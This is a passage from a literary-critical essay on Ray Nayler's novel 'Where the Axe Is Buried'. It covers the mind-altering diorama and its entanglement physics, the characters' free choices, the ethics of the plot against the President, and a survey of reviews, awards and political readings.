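Few people have had this operation, so the experiment alone doesn't show that others do the same. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested volunteers with intact brains in 2005. They showed each volunteer two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and then used a conjuring trick to hand over the one the volunteer had rejected. Most failed to notice, and many explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. But choosing between two strangers' faces matters little to anyone, so the study doesn't show that a dictator's mind could be changed about giving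 up power.

If the diorama works as the novel describes, its victims could not detect the tampering by examining their own reasons, because they would find good ones.

### The entanglement objection

Brian Clegg finds the machine implausible. He thinks building it would take a huge academic team, and he complains that it relies on quantum entanglement "in a way that entanglement simply could not work", much as quacks use the word "quantum" in claims for their treatments.

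The physics supports him. Suppose Palmer and Lilia each hold one particle from each of many entangled pairs. If they measure their particles in the same way, each gets "up" or "down" at random, and their two results are always opposite. But Lilia can't choose her results, so she can't use them to tell him anything. Palmer's results look random whether she is pacing in a clearing or sitting by a fire. They can see the pattern only by comparing results over an ordinary channel, such as a phone call. For the same reason, nobody could use the particles to put a thought into her head.

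Nayler could have given the boxes a radio link, but that would weaken the plot. Lilia tells Palmer that the connection works at any distance, and it keeps working after the Federation cuts off her chat app. Any ordinary signal would have to get past the Federation's firewall. The objection therefore undermines an important part of the story, but the worry about hidden influence still holds, because the people Nayler worries about can already use phones and screens.

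### Who acts freely?

Clark finds some of the novel's strongest moments in characters who have never cared much about personal agency. Palmer shows little curiosity about the systems that run his life until he loses Lilia. Nayler told Benner that Nurlan wants to eat a good dinner and go to sleep. Nikolai knows he is a coward. Each of them does something out of character, and Clark admires Nayler for not making them braver or more resolute than real people are. Most people in an awful system struggle to do even the bare minimum, and others call them heroes when they manage it.

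However, other people have planned much of what these characters do. The Hardcover reviewer says each of them has an important part to play "despite never being quite sure what it is", and the late twist suggests one person was manipulating them all. Krotov is a natural suspect, given what Nayler says about his unlimited view, but that is only a guess.

Lilia notices the problem herself when she has the Birnam device in her kitchen. She thinks it means either death or a way out, so she has a choice, but then she wonders who gave it to her.

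Her choice still seems real. The sender offered her a way out, but she already wanted to return to London, she knew the device could get her killed, and she could have left it in the flour. Palmer's choice seems real too, because he goes after her out of love, even if somebody hoped he would. Nurlan is a harder case. He chose to help Hazal, but she deceived him about the purpose of his errand, so he did not choose what he actually did. If someone had used a diorama on him, he would not even have chosen to help, though he might have felt exactly the same.

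This matters most for the plot against the President. Zoya's principles give her no reason to spare his rule, because he kills his opponents instead of arguing with them and nobody can persuade him to go back to arguing. Letting his body fail without giving him a new one would be a far gentler way to silence him than the way he silenced her friends.

Altering his choices with a machine is harder to defend. It would use technology to override an opponent's will, though Zoya wrote that technology could never overcome disagreement, and it would set a precedent for using the device on anyone else who refuses to listen. The conspirators might reply that one altered tyrant is better than thousands of dead protesters, which is a strong argument, but every later user of the device could make a similar one.

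Putting Zoya's mind in his body creates a different danger. She would have his police, his cameras and a population that has learned to pretend not to notice anything. Nobody could oppose her openly, and by her own book's standard that would make her a monster too. The resistance starts badly by not asking for Zoya's consent. Her visitor announces that she has come to copy her, and the chapter ends before Zoya can reply.

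To stay true to her book, Zoya would have to break the President's main rule and give the power away as soon as she had it. The Federation has fallen by the end of the novel, which is at least consistent with her having done so.

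## What reviewers praised and where they disagree

Publishers Weekly reviewed the novel in December 2024 and admired Nayler's "writerly bravado", but found parts of the story hard to follow. Kirkus Reviews gave it a star, which it reserves for books of exceptional merit. The novelist Declan Burke, in The Irish Times' *The best new sci-fi/fantasy books*, thought it succeeded as both a novel of ideas and a techno-thriller. Big Issue's *Where the Axe is Buried by Ray Nayler review* called it "first-rate writing in any genre", though the reviewer also called the Federation the "Foundation" and once got the title wrong.

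In the SF Encyclopedia entry *Nayler, Ray*, the critic John Clute finds a "grief-stained anger" in Nayler's books and considers him a significant voice of this decade. The longer reviews, most of them in genre magazines, blogs and newsletters, are more divided.

### Awards

Locus, a magazine that covers science fiction publishing, put the novel on its shortlist of the best novels of 2025, according to Grossberg. Its reviewers and editors, joined by outside critics, looked at more than 1,000 titles that year, according to Adelaide Fan Review's *Locus magazine publishes their recommended reading list* (2026). Locus also listed the novel on the ballot for its annual awards, which anyone can vote in. Voters made it one of ten finalists for best science fiction novel, and Nnedi Okorafor's *Death of the Author* won, according to Reactor's *Here Are the Winners of the 2026 Locus Awards* (2026).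 Nayler's novel came seventh.

Members of the Libertarian Futurist Society nominated the novel for the Prometheus Award, which goes to fiction about the conflict between liberty and power. It was one of fourteen nominees but not one of the five finalists (Libertarian Futurist Society, *2026 Prometheus Award Finalists Chosen for Best Novel*, 2026). J. Kenton Pierce's *A Kiss for Damocles* won (Libertarian Futurist Society, *LFS announces 46th Prometheus awards winners*, 2026).

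Nayler's earlier books did better in awards. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Ray Nayler Titles* shows that *The Mountain in the Sea* won the Locus Award for best first novel and was shortlisted for the Nebula and Arthur C. Clarke awards, while *The Tusks of Extinction* won a Hugo. For *Where the Axe Is Buried*, it lists only seventh place in its Locus category. But *The Tusks of Extinction* also came seventh in its Locus category the year it won the Hugo, so one poll is weak evidence of a book's standing.

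### The thriller

Hachette UK sells the novel as a "gripping technological thriller". Brian Clegg had heard the same description, but he writes in *Where the Axe is Buried (SF)* that "It's not that at all" and gives the book three stars. He complains that the opening chapters keep introducing new people in new places, which made it hard for him to identify with any of them or even remember who was who. He also found too many pages of inner monologue, with only brief spurts of dialogue or action.

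Big Issue's reviewer found the story "nerve-shredding", with genuine twists. Deeds compares it to a first-rate spy thriller and says gadgets such as the walking machines people ride in and a wasp-like device Elmira uses added to the excitement.

These reviewers seem to want different things from a thriller. Deeds enjoyed working out how the pieces fit together, and that kind of puzzle needs many pieces. Clegg wanted to identify with a character, which is hard when the viewpoint changes about every nine pages. Alex of The Quill to Live has often praised novels whose separate threads slowly meet, but spent the first hundred or so pages of this one, almost a third of the book, flipping back to check who was working on what.

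The complaint about inner monologue is only partly fair, because characters in danger under the Federation's cameras often have to stand still and think. Nayler could hardly have written the scene with Lilia's flour without it. The complaint is more justified in the London chapters, where Palmer's expression can't get him sent to prison. Even so, Clegg read to the end because he wanted to know how the story ended.

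### One novel or several

Alex thinks the book feels like a few good short stories that share a world but don't quite form one narrative, and would have preferred a set of stories that explored each idea in depth. One neglected idea is the President's accelerated mind, which makes briefings seem to him to run at a third of their normal speed. This could have been a study of a dictator's boredom and brutality, but Alex says Nayler takes us inside his head in that state only once.

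The prime minister plot is the easiest to imagine as a separate novel. The plan to replace the President doesn't seem to depend on energy prices in the Republic, and Nayler could have used Palmer alone to show how people in the West trade freedom for comfort.

The two plots are connected, but the connection appears too late to help a reader who is already lost by page eighty. Deeds says Nurlan's errand is linked to the Federation plot in a way Nurlan knows nothing about. *The Professional Novel* describes a second conspiracy, alongside the one against the President, that undermines the PMs gradually and then all at once. Reading Reality says one person was secretly manipulating every side, which would connect the two plots. Burke sees another link in Lilia's invention, which he thinks could also be the key to ending the PMs' rule.

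The plots also share a theme, which readers can see much earlier. A reader on the site Bookrastinating finds it in the characters' need to stay in contact with another human being and in the ways governments block or distort that contact. This fits Nurlan's chapters particularly well, since he can write to Hazal whenever he likes, but she isn't human. The Federation cuts Lilia off from Palmer, but he still has her diorama, which shows him something true about her. Nurlan's story would be less sad in a separate book, without theirs for comparison.

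Clark offers a more philosophical answer. He counts governments, languages and books as technologies, which people make and then let take on a life of their own. The philosopher Martin Heidegger thought technology reveals the truth about the world, but that modern technology also makes this truth harder to see. Clark says Nayler drops the distinction between old and modern technology by showing that people can live mechanically with either. If so, a novel about only the PMs would have let readers blame the computers, and one about only the Federation would have let Western readers blame a foreign dictator. That seems a good reason to put both in one book, even if Nayler could have made the first hundred pages easier to follow.

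### Characters and prose

Kirkus Reviews calls all the characters "well rounded", while the book blog Boltax calls many of them "ciphers with no interiority". Boltax's complaint seems to conflict with Clegg's about pages of inner monologue, but both could be fair if the characters spend most of those pages thinking about the system they live under. When Lilia tries to work out which words to her father lost her thirty points, the scene explains the scoring very well, but almost anyone in the Federation could have had the same thoughts. The Boltax blogger also admits to reading the book at the wrong time, while watching their own country slide towards fascism.

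Alex didn't care much about many of the characters either. Their lives were miserable in the way lives in dystopias usually are, but they "lacked tragedy". Grossberg, by contrast, compares reading the novel to watching the great tragedies, from the Greeks to Shakespeare, which shake people out of their comfort and make them want to work for a freer world. Grossberg may have been moved by what happens to whole societies, while Alex needed to see tragedy in the lives of individual characters.

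SciFi Mind likewise finds the novel less visceral than *1984*. Orwell stays with one man, Winston Smith, through his love affair, arrest and torture, while Nayler divides his attention among half a dozen people. Nayler probably had to give up some force to show two systems. Kirkus Reviews jokes that his world makes Orwell's Airstrip One look like a summer camp, but that doesn't necessarily make his novel more powerful.

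Reviewers who defend the characters mostly like them for their weakness. Burke praises Nayler for grounding a story about technology in human weakness, and Clark admires him for refusing to make ordinary people heroic.

Most reviewers who choose between this novel and Nayler's debut, *The Mountain in the Sea*, choose the debut. Deeds loved the debut but only enjoyed the new novel, mainly because its characters were less interesting and less rounded. Clegg also preferred the debut, and Alex thinks its ideas had more room to develop. The Metaphorosis reviewer on Hardcover disagrees, giving the new novel 4.5 stars and calling *The Mountain in the Sea* good but "a little cold". Yon counted the debut among his favourite books of 2023 and expected the new novel to be among his best reads of 2025.

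Nayler has since published *Palaces of the Crow* (May 2026), about three teenagers hiding in the forests of Lithuania during the Second World War, and crows that are more intelligent than real ones. tarvolon (2026), in *Historical Speculative Novel Review*, thinks it may be his best book yet. The novel has three main viewpoint characters, about half as many as *Where the Axe Is Buried*.

Speculiction's reviewer is the harshest on the prose, calling it "workaday" and saying it gets the story from A to B to C without making anyone care whether the characters are oppressed. Publishers Weekly praises the scene-setting and quotes a description of a city made of mismatched fragments, including an onion dome and the skeleton of an office tower.

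*The Professional Novel* partly agrees with each. Its author finds the book "almost aggressively professional", with smooth suspense and quick world-building but few surprising thoughts, and likes it most for its moods. In one scene, an old military walking machine, still in camouflage paint from a "Finnish border war", kneels in the taiga to let a woman climb in, then trudges off until it stalls in the mud. In another, somebody has disabled every AI-driven machine, and an old man drives a petrol car for the first time in years and gives people rides. Driving had been illegal, and he remembers crossing the country with friends when he was young. The essay's author thinks William Gibson's *Pattern Recognition* (2003) handles suspense and endings less smoothly than Nayler's novel but has stranger, more memorable observations, for example about grief after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

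The extracts from *The Forever Argument* work less well. Clegg says that novelists who quote from a book that is supposed to change the world usually end up with "wishy-washy platitudes", and that Nayler has too. The banned book reminded Yon of Philip K. Dick's *The Man in the High Castle*. Dick had an easier job. His characters live under Axis rule and pass around a novel in which the Axis lost the war, so it is obvious why their rulers would hate it. Zoya's maxims are much more general, and readers have to take their effect largely on trust. If reading a book carried a death sentence, people might memorize it even if it was badly written, but that doesn't explain how the book became dangerous in the first place.

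Burke calls Nayler "a more erudite and emotionally engaging Philip K Dick." Speculiction's reviewer recommends Dick's *The Simulacra* instead, saying it also has a clone leader and weak prose but at least has a lively plot. The ruler in Dick's book is actually an android, and a series of actresses play the First Lady, who holds more power than he does. Nayler instead has one man play a series of presidents.

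### The political readings

Grossberg finds a libertarian argument in the novel. He thinks authoritarianism grows out of the state itself, which he defines, following the sociologist Max Weber, by its monopoly on the legitimate use of force. In *From Doctorow and Tchaikovsky to Nayler and Scalzi* (2026), he singles out the novel's critique of how badly even well-intentioned politics can go wrong. Much of the story fits this reading. Lilia reflects that Palmer, who had only found governments annoying, now has to learn that a government is something to fear. Both systems fall, and people begin to organise their own small communities.

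Grossberg concedes that Nayler may not go as far as he does, and Nayler's acknowledgments suggest that he doesn't. In a passage Yon quotes from them, Nayler complains about an economy in which people survive by "monetizing every element of one's life and identity". A libertarian could blame the state for some of this, but a smaller state would not stop Palmer's employer from docking his pay. The Prometheus judges, whose committee Grossberg chairs, may have noticed this difference in views. They chose finalists such as *A Kiss for Damocles*, which the Libertarian Futurist Society praises for its treatment of free trade and self-defence as a foundation for civilisation. They may just have preferred the other books.

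Doctorow's review criticizes billionaires, and Nayler's worries about data and steered choices support part of his case. Those worries fit London, where the cameras serve companies, better than the Federation, where the police watch Lilia to keep one man in office. Doctorow gives Larry Ellison as his own example of where such ideas could lead. It's a good example, but readers don't need it to understand the book.

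The Trump reading in Speculiction has the least support. Publishers Weekly reviewed the novel before Trump's second term began, and Nayler says the idea grew out of books about western China. American readers understandably made the connection, though. Deeds, who otherwise enjoyed the book, found its theme depressing to read about in the United States in 2025.

Speculiction also thinks the novel condemns all authoritarianism but flirts with socialism, because the PMs interfere in the free market. But the PMs leave private companies, such as Palmer's employer, in place. A government that caps energy use or sets prices is regulating a market economy, and many governments that are not usually called socialist have done the same.

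The reviewer has a better point about nuance. He or she says that literacy rose greatly under Mao, and that a serious novel about authoritarian rule should show what such regimes achieve as well as what they destroy. Nayler does this for the PMs, with their record on poverty and carbon emissions, but he credits the Federation with almost nothing. This seems deliberate, since in his acknowledgments he asks only how to remove such a dictator. The novel doesn't explain why people sometimes support a dictator willingly.

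*The Professional Novel* offers the reading closest to the text, finding a "vaguely liberal, pro-democracy, anarchist spirit" in the novel and no programme of the left or right. It also suggests that the real enemy may be the state, which it calls the most famous artificial intelligence of all. That is probably too narrow, because Zoya writes that every human power becomes monstrous once people grow complacent about it, and her warning applies equally to an employer or the council of one of the new settlements.
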